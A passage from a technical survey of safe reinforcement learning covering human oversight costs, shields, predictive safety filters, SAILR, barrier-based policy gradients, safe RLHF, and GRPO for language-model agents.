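where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per judgment, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the imitator needs to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. The Pong estimates given earlier, in which the labor rose sharply once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, come from this formula.

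Human oversight also takes more labor when dangers are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, some of which have ledges the agent can fall from, Saunders and colleagues expected an agent to need about 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimated that overseeing it would take a year or more. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, the fastest they consider possible for a person, the work would take 347 eight-hour days.

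A more data-efficient agent could reduce this labor by reaching all the rooms sooner, or increase it, as in Pong, by making catastrophes rare too soon. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest agents that explore aggressively at the start, while someone is there to block unsafe actions. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent nears unfamiliar territory, but the program that decides when to call must never overlook a new danger.

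In a 2018 summary of the work, Saunders and colleagues called constant human oversight prohibitively expensive for the algorithms of the time. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), operators in robot training generally still have to monitor the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correct action. The paper proposes giving this work to a second agent that learns alongside the policy, while keeping human takeover as a fallback.

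### Automatic checks and what they need to know

An automatic check removes the need for this labor but requires knowledge of the system. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states that, for a hard guarantee, the check may accept an action only if it has verified that every state the action could lead to is safe, and that the agent can stay safe from each of those states until the end of the episode. The check can meet this requirement even if it rejects some safe actions.

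To verify this, the check needs a model that covers everything the real system might do. The model can be much simpler than the real dynamics. For example, it can treat a pedestrian as a circle whose radius grows at running speed. The guarantee isn't available without such a model.

The main kinds of automatic check need different knowledge:

| Check | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
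| Shield | Blocks actions that could make a formal rule impossible to keep | The rule, and a model covering every relevant behavior of the environment |
| Safety layer | Makes the smallest change that keeps the next step safe | A prediction of the action's immediate effect |
| Predictive filter | Makes the smallest change that leaves a safe plan available | A model of the dynamics, a bound on its errors, and a set of states in which a known controller stays safe |
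| Safe directions | Weakens motion toward a limit and leaves motion along it | Formulas for the limits, and a model in which actions have a linear effect |

Designers usually write a shield's rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen. It suits rules about the order of events, such as "never open the door before the machine has stopped."

A safety layer needs the least knowledge, but checking only one step ahead is often not enough. Suppose a robot has a top speed of 2 units per second, can slow down by at most 1 unit per second every second, and acts ten times a second. At top speed, it covers 0.2 units per step and needs 2 units to stop. If it is heading for a boundary 0.25 units away at that speed, it will still be inside after the next step whatever it does, so a one-step check allows any action. After that step, it is about 0.05 units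 from the boundary and can't stop in time.

A predictive filter would have intervened about 2 units before the boundary. At every step, it searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, that keeps the robot within its limits over a planning horizon, and that ends in a state from which a known controller can keep it safe. The plan has to work for every model error up to the stated bound. This search takes a lot of computation. Control barrier functions can be much faster to run. They measure how close a state is to danger and limit how fast that measure may worsen, but finding a suitable function is difficult.

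Some filters allow a small chance of failure, so an agent that needs more training steps can reach more unsafe states. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, combine a policy gradient with a predictive filter for a system whose linear dynamics are known. They prove that if the filter tolerates a failure probability of $\epsilon$, the expected number of unsafe states in $T$ training steps is at most $\epsilon T$. With their setting of $\epsilon = 0.01$, that bound is 10,000 unsafe states in a million steps. Their simulated drone reached no unsafe states, because they also kept it slightly inside the true limits.

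The last row of the table describes ATACOM, a method for robots. If $k(s) \le 0$ means that a limit holds, and an action $u$ changes the state at the rate $f(s) + G(s)u$, then $k$ changes at the rate

$$\nabla k(s)^\top \big(f(s) + G(s)\,u\big).$$

Near the boundary, ATACOM scales down the part of the action that would move the robot across it. The original version also scaled down motion away from the boundary, so a robot that got close had trouble leaving, and this slowed early learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the restriction only when an action would increase $k$, moving the robot toward the boundary.

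In simulated air hockey and drone tasks, with 15 runs each, this change made learning faster. Violations stayed close to zero and were mostly no higher than without it, except in the first stage of training, when the looser restriction let the robot move more. Small violations remained in air hockey, which Magliano and colleagues attribute to faster motion and a model that left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller. Constraints can also help an agent learn, as SAC couldn't learn the hardest task, hitting a puck with a KUKA robot arm, without them.

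### Comparing each action with a backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present a check called SAILR that can work with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It requires a backup policy $\mu$, such as braking, that is likely to stay safe from the start of an episode. It also requires an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the probability of an eventual failure if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup then takes over. (The probability is discounted, so later failures count for less.) SAILR intervenes when

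$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta ,$$

that is, when the proposed action is more dangerous than the backup by more than a threshold $\eta$.

Suppose $\eta = 0.05$. If the backup has a 2 percent chance of failure and the proposed action has a 10 percent chance, SAILR blocks the action. If the agent is already in danger, with a 60 percent chance of failure under the backup and 58 percent under the proposed action, SAILR allows the action. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 5 percent would switch to the backup in the second case, even though the backup is slightly riskier.

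After an intervention, the backup guides the real system to safety, but the learner's data records the episode as ending at the intervention, with a penalty for triggering the check. The learner therefore solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a cost limit.

Wagener and colleagues prove separate guarantees for training and deployment. With the check in place, the probability of failure is at most

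$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the backup's estimated risk from the start and $\sigma$ allows for errors in $\bar Q$. This holds for every policy the learner might produce, including an untrained one. With the check removed, and a penalty of 1 for each intervention, the bound rises by $\varepsilon$, the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best possible return in the altered problem.

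If $\bar Q$ is accurate and $\eta$ is zero, the agent is as safe as the backup throughout training. But at $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold of 0.08 that Wagener and colleagues used in one experiment adds 8 to the bound, which makes it useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the increase to one percentage point would require $\sigma + \eta$ to be at most 0.0001. The deployment guarantee requires similar precision. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return can be as high as 100, and a shortfall of only 0.01 adds another percentage point.

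The check can also leave the learned policy's return below that of the best safe policy, by up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the check would have interrupted the best safe policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1 percent chance of interruption could lower the return by 2 points out of 100.

The experiments used PPO as the learner. In one, a point robot with the speed and braking limits of the example above earned reward for racing around a circle but had to stay in a narrower strip. In the other, HalfCheetah had to run while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with CPO, with a Lagrangian version of PPO, and with a variant of that Lagrangian version that filters actions using a learned critic.

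SAILR had far fewer violations during training than any of these methods, and orders of magnitude fewer on HalfCheetah. On the point robot's task, its final policies also earned more reward and were safer when run without the check. On HalfCheetah, they performed about as well as CPO's. But Pfrommer and colleagues note that SAILR still sometimes violated the constraints during training.

The comparison also leaves out the data needed to build the check. One version of $\bar Q$ for the point robot was a neural network trained on 10 million state-action pairs, spread evenly over the whole range, while PPO itself trained for only 2 million steps. For each pair, a simulator applied the action and then followed the backup to see what happened. A real robot couldn't collect this data safely, because many of the starting states are right beside the boundary.

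Another version calculated $\bar Q$ with a model of the robot. When Wagener and colleagues gave the model half the true mass, it predicted a stopping distance from top speed of 1 unit instead of 2. Violations accumulated during training, and the policy became unstable. Assigning some cost to positions within half a unit of the boundary made violations much rarer, so a safety margin can make up for some errors in the model.

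### Filtering a drone's actions during training

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how a predictive filter affects PPO. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. They filtered its actions, penalized it in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and started episodes only from states from which the filter could find a safe plan.

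With all three changes, 0.22 percent of training steps violated a limit. Without them, 83 percent did, or 67 percent with the most effective of several penalties for violations. The test was hard for ordinary PPO because following the figure eight exactly meant leaving the slightly smaller permitted area. The filtered agent had a few violations because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it couldn't find a fully safe plan. CPO and a one-step safety layer did not learn the task.

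The filter also made learning more efficient, since the agent didn't spend time on crashes and other states it would never need to visit. The agent passed a return of 200, out of a possible 250, with 2.5 times fewer interactions than PPO without a penalty. Needing fewer interactions improved safety much less than the filter's direct effect, which made violations about 300 times rarer per step. Each training step took around five times as long to compute, so the filter doesn't necessarily shorten training in a fast simulator, even though it reduces the number of interactions.

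The protection was weaker in a more realistic simulation, which included the drone's internal software and random variation. Violations fell from 48 percent of steps to between 3 and 12 percent, depending on the correction penalty, compared with 14 percent under a plain penalty for violations. The filter's model was less accurate in this simulation. The largest error the researchers measured was 0.127, but they treated the biggest errors as outliers and gave the filter a bound of 0.052, so its guarantee didn't cover errors above that. The researchers then flew the trained policies on a real drone, but did none of the training on it.

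### Which action gets the credit

When a check replaces an action during on-policy training, the program needs to record the original action sampled from the policy, even though the replacement produced the reward. This is because the policy gradient is an average over the policy's own actions.

A small example shows the bias. A robot can steer around a hazard, for a return of 1, or brake, for a return of 0. It can also drive at the hazard, but the check replaces that action with braking, so the return is again 0. The policy has a separate logit for each action and starts by choosing each with probability 1/3. Its baseline is the average return, 1/3. The table shows the expected gradient for each logit.

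| Action | Recording the proposed action | Recording the executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Steer around | +2/9 | +2/9 |
| Brake | −1/9 | −2/9 |
| Drive at the hazard | −1/9 | 0 |

If the program records executed actions, the learning update penalizes braking when the robot tries to drive at the hazard. The logit for the dangerous action doesn't fall, so the policy comes to prefer it to braking. Recording the proposed action gives the correct gradient for an environment that includes the safety check. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore say that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action.

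Off-policy methods can use overridden actions more freely, because their critics can learn from an action regardless of who chose it. HIL-SERL, a robot training system that *UniIntervene++* describes, stores human corrections with both its demonstrations and its own experience. The corrections then provide useful training data as well as preventing harm.

Recording the right action doesn't solve another problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. Suppose the sharpest safe turn is 0.3. A filter that picks the nearest safe action changes both 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.3, so both proposals earn the same reward. The policy gets no signal that 0.4 is closer to being safe.

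An alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate gradients through it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) shows that the gradient of the filtered policy is generally biased if the calculation leaves the filter out. But with the filter included, aliasing makes the gradient zero in some directions, because changing the proposal from 0.9 to 0.8, for example, doesn't change the executed turn. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing harmed this design more than the one that treats the filter as part of the environment.

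Both designs work better with a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. A proposal of 0.9 is then penalized more than one of 0.4, which pushes the policy toward the safe range. With a suitable penalty, calculating gradients through the filter matched or outperformed the simpler design in a range of tests. The theory behind the comparison covers basic policy gradients but not PPO or SAC. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone, a penalty for each intervention also improved training. Replacing unsafe actions outright is simpler than moving them to the nearest safe action, and it also did better on average in those tests.

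### Taking the filter away

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to be safe by itself. If the filter turns every reckless proposal into a sensible action, the policy can earn a high return while continuing to make reckless proposals. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their simulated drone policies with and without the filter:

| Weight of the correction penalty | Return with the filter | Return without it |
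|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy that earned the highest return with the filter was almost useless without it. A penalty ten times as large removed this dependence and reduced return only slightly. Larger penalties also made violations less frequent, but every policy still violated some limits when flown without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the filter in place after training.

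SAILR's penalty is meant to make the check unnecessary at deployment, but this depends on how the check works. On HalfCheetah, Wagener and colleagues also tried a simple rule that intervened if the next step would take the body too close to its height limits. There were no violations during training, yet the final policies were consistently unsafe without the rule. (The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulator ended the episode at every intervention, and nobody can stop a real robot halfway through a fall.)

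The likely reason is that the agent could reach states where the rule blocked every action. Suppose entering such a state earns a reward of 1, followed by a penalty of 0.1 when the rule intervenes. The total is about 0.9, so the agent learns to go there if the safe route earns nothing. Without the rule, the same behavior leads to a failure. SAILR avoids this problem by comparing actions with the backup, because every state has at least one action that is no more dangerous than the backup and so stays available.

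Pfrommer and colleagues prove that their own correction penalty makes the filter unnecessary, as long as training finds the policy with the highest penalized return. Their simulated drone completed full episodes without the filter, although they reported only the best five of ten training runs. Training seldom reaches an optimum, so they suggest checking how much the filter would still change the policy's actions in different states. Large corrections show where the policy remains unsafe, and the designer can identify those states without letting the robot act in them.

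## What can be guaranteed during training, and what must be known beforehand

Every safety check in the previous section relies on some prior knowledge of the danger, whether held by a person or built into a model or backup controller. Without any such knowledge, no method can guarantee that an agent will survive training when a single mistake is fatal, however little data the agent needs.

### Two levers, one of them fatal

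Suppose an agent must pull one of two levers that look identical. In one possible world, lever A is fatal and lever B brings reward forever. In another, the effects are swapped. The agent can learn which world it is in only by pulling a lever, so before its first pull it has the same information in both worlds and chooses A with the same probability $p$. It dies with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second, and at least one of these is 50 percent or more.

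*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Theorists avoid it by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, that it has enough prior knowledge, or that it can ask for help. Training in a simulator makes every error recoverable. Some theoretical work instead judges an agent only by how well it acts in the situation it has reached. By that standard, an agent that has pulled the fatal lever performs perfectly, because no later action could improve its reward.

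Allowing the agent to do nothing helps only partly. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), the agent can always abstain safely, but acting can cause unlimited losses. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can then have infinite expected regret (its shortfall in reward compared with a better policy). If every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out when acting would be better than abstaining.

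Asking for help also requires assumptions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can become self-sufficient if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and if lessons from one state carry over to similar ones. Learning may still be very slow. With states described by $n$ numbers, the 2025 bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on average regret per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps when $n = 1$ and about 4 million times as many when $n = 10$.

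### What guarantees rely on

Most guarantees for safety during training combine several kinds of prior knowledge:

- A safe starting policy, since otherwise the first episode may already break the limit. SAILR's backup policy has a similar role.
- A margin between that policy's cost and the limit. An agent that starts exactly at the limit has no room to try anything.
- Smoothness, meaning that a small change in the state, the action or the network's weights has a limited effect. The designer often has to know a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it.
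- A model of the environment, which may be incomplete as long as it includes everything the real system might do.

### Violations that cancel out

Guarantees also differ in what they cover. The weakest common kind ensures only that the average violation is small by the end of training. A stronger kind limits the total violation over the whole run. The strongest ensures that, with high probability, every policy used during training stays within the limit.

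Researchers define total violation in two ways. If $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$ and $d$ is the limit, the two definitions are

$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_C(\pi_k)-d\big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the first sum, a cautious episode can cancel out a dangerous one. The table applies both definitions to four episodes with a limit of 25 unsafe steps.

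| Episode | Expected cost | Difference from the limit | Excess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +40 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Total violation | | 0 | 45 |

This run has no violation if episodes below the limit can cancel those above it. Without cancelling, it has 45 unsafe steps above the limit. The agent's caution in the second and fourth episodes does not undo any injuries it caused in the first.

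*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) notes that a bound on violation without cancellation implies a bound with cancellation, but not the reverse. The distinction matters most for Lagrangian methods, because their cost tends to swing above and below the limit. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that such methods can keep violation without cancellation to the order of $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) also counts only the positive terms in its totals. With a $\sqrt{K}$ bound, the average violation per episode shrinks toward zero, but the total may keep growing, since 100 times as many episodes allows 10 times as much violation.

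The final policy can also be unsafe even when the average is safe, if violations oscillate and training stops at a peak. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) therefore proves that the last policy converges, not only the average. CPO's per-update bound applies to each policy, but it is usually too loose to rule out serious violations.

### A barrier at the limit

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that a policy-gradient method can keep every policy within the limit with high probability, without a model or a simulator. The method starts from a policy known to be safe. Let $m(\theta) = d - J_C(\theta)$ be the margin of a policy with weights $\theta$, and $J_R(\theta)$ its expected return. With one constraint, the agent maximizes

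$$B(\theta) = J_R(\theta) + \eta \log m(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the margin approaches zero, so no finite reward is worth reaching the limit. The gradient is

$$\nabla B = \nabla J_R - \frac{\eta}{m}\,\nabla J_C .$$

This is the gradient of a Lagrangian method whose multiplier is $\eta/m$. With $\eta = 1$, the multiplier is 0.05 at a margin of 20 unsafe steps, 1 at a margin of 1, and 10 at a margin of 0.1. The multiplier depends on the current margin instead of past violations, so it doesn't lag behind the cost, and it discourages unsafe steps before the policy crosses the limit.

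The barrier also stops the policy short of the limit. Suppose that allowing one more unsafe step per episode would add 0.5 to the return. With $\eta = 1$, the policy settles where $1/m = 0.5$, which is 2 steps below the limit, and its return is 1 lower than it would be at the limit. This matches the general theory, in which a perfectly optimized barrier reduces the return by at most $\eta$ for each constraint. A smaller $\eta$ gives a better final policy but lets it come closer to the limit.

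A large update could still jump over the barrier, so the method limits the length of each one. Let $a$ be a cautious estimate of the margin, $b$ an upper bound on how fast the margin changes in the direction of the update, and $M$ a bound on its curvature. The length of the update is at most

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{Ma} + 2b}.$$

An update of length $\ell$ can shrink the margin by at most $b\ell + M\ell^2/2$, and the rule keeps this bound below half of $a$. For example, with $a = 4$, $b = 10$ and $M = 100$, the update can be at most 0.1 long, so the margin shrinks by at most 1.5. A second limit on the update ensures that it improves the objective.

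Successive updates could still keep halving the margin. Ni and Kamgarpour rule this out by assuming that, near the limit, some change to the weights always increases the margin at no less than some minimum rate. The margin then never falls below a fixed multiple of $\eta$. In their example without this property, the policy can come within about $e^{-1/\eta}$ of the limit. That is about 0.00005 when $\eta = 0.1$, and the agent would need extremely accurate estimates to stay safe there.

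### The price in samples

The barrier needs a lot of data because it divides by an estimated margin. If the true margin is 0.1, an error of 0.05 can double the multiplier. At a margin of 10, the same error hardly changes it. To reach a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the method uses an $\eta$ proportional to $\varepsilon$, about $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes per update and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. The total is of order $1/\varepsilon^6$ episodes, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as much data.

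Extending the guarantee from one update to a whole run requires a much smaller increase in batch size. For a 99 percent chance that all of the Car robot's 333 updates are safe, each update can have only a 0.003 percent chance of failure. Because batch size grows with the logarithm of the inverse of this probability, batches would be only about 2.3 times as large as for a 1 percent chance of failure per update.

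Ni and Kamgarpour compare the method, LB-SGD, with earlier policy-gradient algorithms. In their table, "simulator" means a simulator that the agent can start from any state.

| Algorithm | Type of policy | Samples needed | Violation | Needs a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Softmax table | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | At most about $\varepsilon$ on average | Yes |
| PD-NAC | Softmax table | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | At most about $\varepsilon$ on average | No |
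| CRPO | Neural softmax | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | At most about $\varepsilon$ on average | Yes |
| C-NPG-PDA | Fisher non-degenerate | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Zero on average | Yes |
| RPG-PD | Log-linear | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | Zero for the last policy | Yes |
| LB-SGD | Softmax table or Fisher non-degenerate | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Every policy safe with high probability | No |

Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in LB-SGD's sample count, compared with C-NPG-PDA, to safe exploration. This factor is 100 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But C-NPG-PDA also has a simulator, and the difference between NPG-PD and PD-NAC suggests that a simulator alone can save a great deal of data. PD-NAC has no simulator and needs the same order of samples as LB-SGD for a much weaker guarantee. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the extra data is due to safety. Ni and Kamgarpour also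 leave open whether every method that keeps all its policies safe must need this much data.

In a small grid world, LB-SGD stayed safe while converging to the best policy, but it needed larger batches near the safety limit. An earlier barrier method with a fixed step size had to be tuned by hand to stay safe.

### Why allowing no violation costs more

The effect of strictness on the number of episodes needed is clearer for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies a model-based algorithm that learns by acting in the environment. The table shows how many episodes it needs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

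| Requirement on the returned policy | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Relaxed: return within $\varepsilon$ of the best, cost at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Strict: return within $\varepsilon$ of the best, cost within the limit | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

$\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the cost limit. The relaxed bound matches the known minimum for learning without a cost limit, so a constraint that allows small violations adds almost nothing to the data needed. The strict requirement multiplies the number of episodes by $H^2/\zeta^2$. With 1,000 steps per episode and a limit of 25 unsafe steps, this factor is 1,600 if some policy avoids every unsafe step. If the safest policy averages 20 unsafe steps, $\zeta$ is 5 and the factor is 40,000.

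To see where this factor comes from, suppose the agent aims for a stricter limit, $d - \Delta$, so that errors in its cost estimates can't push it above $d$. It can reduce its cost by $\Delta$ by following the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes. Each of these episodes can lose up to $H$ in reward, for an average loss of up to $\Delta H/\zeta$. Keeping that loss below $\varepsilon/2$ requires

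$$\Delta \le \frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

With $H = 1{,}000$, $\zeta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, the safety margin $\Delta$ is only 0.025 unsafe steps per episode. The agent has to estimate the expected number of unsafe steps that precisely, and the number of episodes this takes grows as $1/\Delta^2$. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

Even the strict version guarantees only deployed-policy safety. During training, the algorithm deliberately uses low estimates of cost to encourage exploration. The policy it returns picks one of the training policies at random for each episode, and whether that mixture meets the limit depends on violation with cancelling. If the four policies in the earlier example were the whole run, the mixture would have an expected cost of 25 and count as safe.

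### Keeping every policy within the limit

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee that every policy used in training meets the limit with high probability. Their algorithms handle several reward functions at once, but the safety mechanism doesn't depend on this. The designer must supply a policy that is strictly within the limit and know its expected cost, $c_0$. Before each episode, the agent follows this safe policy with probability

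$$\psi = \frac{U-d}{U-c_0},$$

where $U$ is a cautious estimate of the learned policy's cost. Otherwise it follows the learned policy for the whole episode. (If $U$ is already within the limit, $\psi$ is zero.)

With a limit of 25, $c_0 = 10$ and $U = 40$, the agent follows each policy half the time and averages at most 25 unsafe steps. In the first episode, when $U$ could be as high as 1,000, it follows the safe policy with a probability of 98.5 percent. The guarantee holds because the random choice counts as part of the policy. But the limit applies only to the average, so the agent can still spend whole episodes following a policy that averages 40 unsafe steps.

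Here too, a smaller margin means that more episodes are needed. The main safety term in the bound on lost reward grows as $1/(d-c_0)^2$ and shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes, so with half the margin, it takes 16 times as many episodes to bring that term down to the same level.

If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the agent first runs that policy repeatedly to measure the cost. With 1,000 steps per episode, a true margin of 15, a million episodes in total and 99 percent confidence, this can take up to about 700,000 episodes in theory. If the designer doesn't know a safe policy either, the agent has to find one and may break the limit while searching. The bound on the total violation then doesn't keep growing with the length of training, but it can be very large. For a tiny problem with six states, three actions, ten steps per episode and a margin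 of 1, the search may take on the order of a million episodes.

### Learning from human judgments

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the barrier method to language models trained on human judgments. Evaluators compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also judge whether single answers are harmless enough. The agent never observes a numerical reward or cost, so the method estimates the margin and the gradients from the share of positive judgments.

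To estimate a gradient, the program changes the weights slightly in many random directions and asks evaluators to compare the new answers with the old ones. Each pair of answers uses the same random seed, so any difference between them comes from the change in the weights. People see the answers these altered policies produce, so Chen and colleagues require the altered policies to be safe as well. They prove that if the starting policy is safe, every policy the method runs stays within the limit with high probability.

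Tests of the barrier method used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with 300 updates and three runs. Other models simulated the evaluators. The barrier method produced no unsafe policies, and its average helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A method that adjusts its penalty during training, as Lagrangian methods do, reached 2.94, but 43.5 percent of its policies broke the limit. Its safe policies alone averaged 2.86, so the barrier method's caution reduced performance.

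The experiment trained only eight parameters. With $W$ parameters, the bound on the number of human judgments is of order $\varepsilon^{-8} + W^5\varepsilon^{-7}$. The factor $W^5$ is about 33,000 for eight parameters and $10^{30}$ for a million. Based on the settings that Chen and colleagues report, even this small experiment used about 157 million simulated judgments per run.

### How far a safe zone can grow

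Some machines must stay within the limit at every step, not only on average. In such cases, the agent can start in a small zone known to be safe and expand it using what it learns there.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the example of a rover on Mars. The rover can predict where each action will take it, but it isn't told which terrain is safe beyond a starting set of safe locations. It is also given a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how quickly safety can change with distance. If the safety value at its current location is, with high confidence, at least 3 above the threshold, and $L = 1.5$, then every location within a distance of 2 is safe with the same confidence. The rover adds such a location to the set it may visit only if it can reach it and return safely, which excludes a safe crater that it couldn't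 climb out of.

Murali and colleagues prove that every step their algorithm takes is safe with high probability. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, it had no violations and found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in far less computing time.

The problem is harder if the agent doesn't know where its actions lead. Yang and colleagues, in their work on feasible zones, start with an uncertain model that lists every possible next state for each action. An action belongs to the zone only if each of those states is safe and has another action in the zone available. Exploration then repeats two steps:

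1. The agent finds the largest zone that is safe under the current model and tries every action inside it.
2. It uses the results, along with a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, to rule out possible next states for actions outside the zone.

The zone never shrinks, and the process ends when neither the zone nor the model can improve. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it rules out some possibilities outside it, which is why methods like this need an assumption about smoothness.

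The final zone may be much smaller than what is truly safe. In simulations of a simple moving object, the true Lipschitz constant was 1.73:

| Lipschitz constant used | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Setting the constant slightly more cautiously stopped exploration almost immediately. The result was just as sensitive to the size of the region where the model was exact at the start. On a simulated pendulum with the default settings, the zone reached only about 52 percent of its possible size.

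Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high constant and lowering it until the result is reasonable, but never below the true value. But on a real machine the designer may not know that value, so lowering the constant because the zone seems too small could remove the guarantee without any warning.

### Where large neural networks break the assumptions

The bounds for finite problems grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A neural network can treat similar texts alike, but the bounds don't account for this.

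The barrier method avoids counting states but requires a bound on how sharply the policy can respond to changes in its weights. In a deep network, the effect of changing one layer depends on the weights in later layers, so there may be no single bound that holds for all weights. An update may cross the limit if the designer's estimate is too low, and updates become tiny if it is very high. The bound on the curvature of the return and cost also contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

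Ni and Kamgarpour's convergence proof also assumes Fisher non-degeneracy, which means that changing the weights in any direction has at least some minimum effect on the action probabilities. They show that neural softmax policies, the kind used in language models, fail this condition as they become nearly deterministic. In the earlier lever task, the corresponding quantity is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$. The safety proof doesn't use this assumption, so a network that fails it could still stay within the limit but might never learn a good policy.

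It is also hard to assume that the dynamics are smooth. A robot's foot that is a millimeter too low can catch on a step, and one changed character in a command can make a software agent delete the wrong folder. A safe starting policy is easier to supply. Chen and colleagues suggest using a language model already trained on examples of good answers, provided it meets the limit with some margin. Someone still has to measure that margin before training begins, in the situations the agent will face.

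## On-policy training of language-model agents

The guarantees for small problems don't extend to large language models, but developers now train these models on-policy at a very large scale. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in existing text. It then attempts tasks such as solving a math problem or repairing a program, and reinforcement learning makes successful behavior more likely. A bad attempt does little harm if the model only writes text, but an agent that can run commands or use a browser can do damage while it is still learning.

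### Learning from a group of attempts

A widely used algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an adaptation of PPO. PPO's critic takes a lot of memory when the policy is a large language model. As Shen and colleagues explain, GRPO drops the critic and compares attempts at the same task with one another. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy makes several separate attempts at a task, such as 16.
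2. A program scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm calculates how far each score is above or below the group's average.
4. The update makes every token in the above-average attempts more probable and every token in the below-average ones less probable, with a limit on the importance ratios like PPO's.
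5. The program discards the attempts, and the updated policy makes new ones.

If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

The average acts as the baseline, because it estimates how well the current policy does on this task. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight, as the table shows for a group of 16.

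| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

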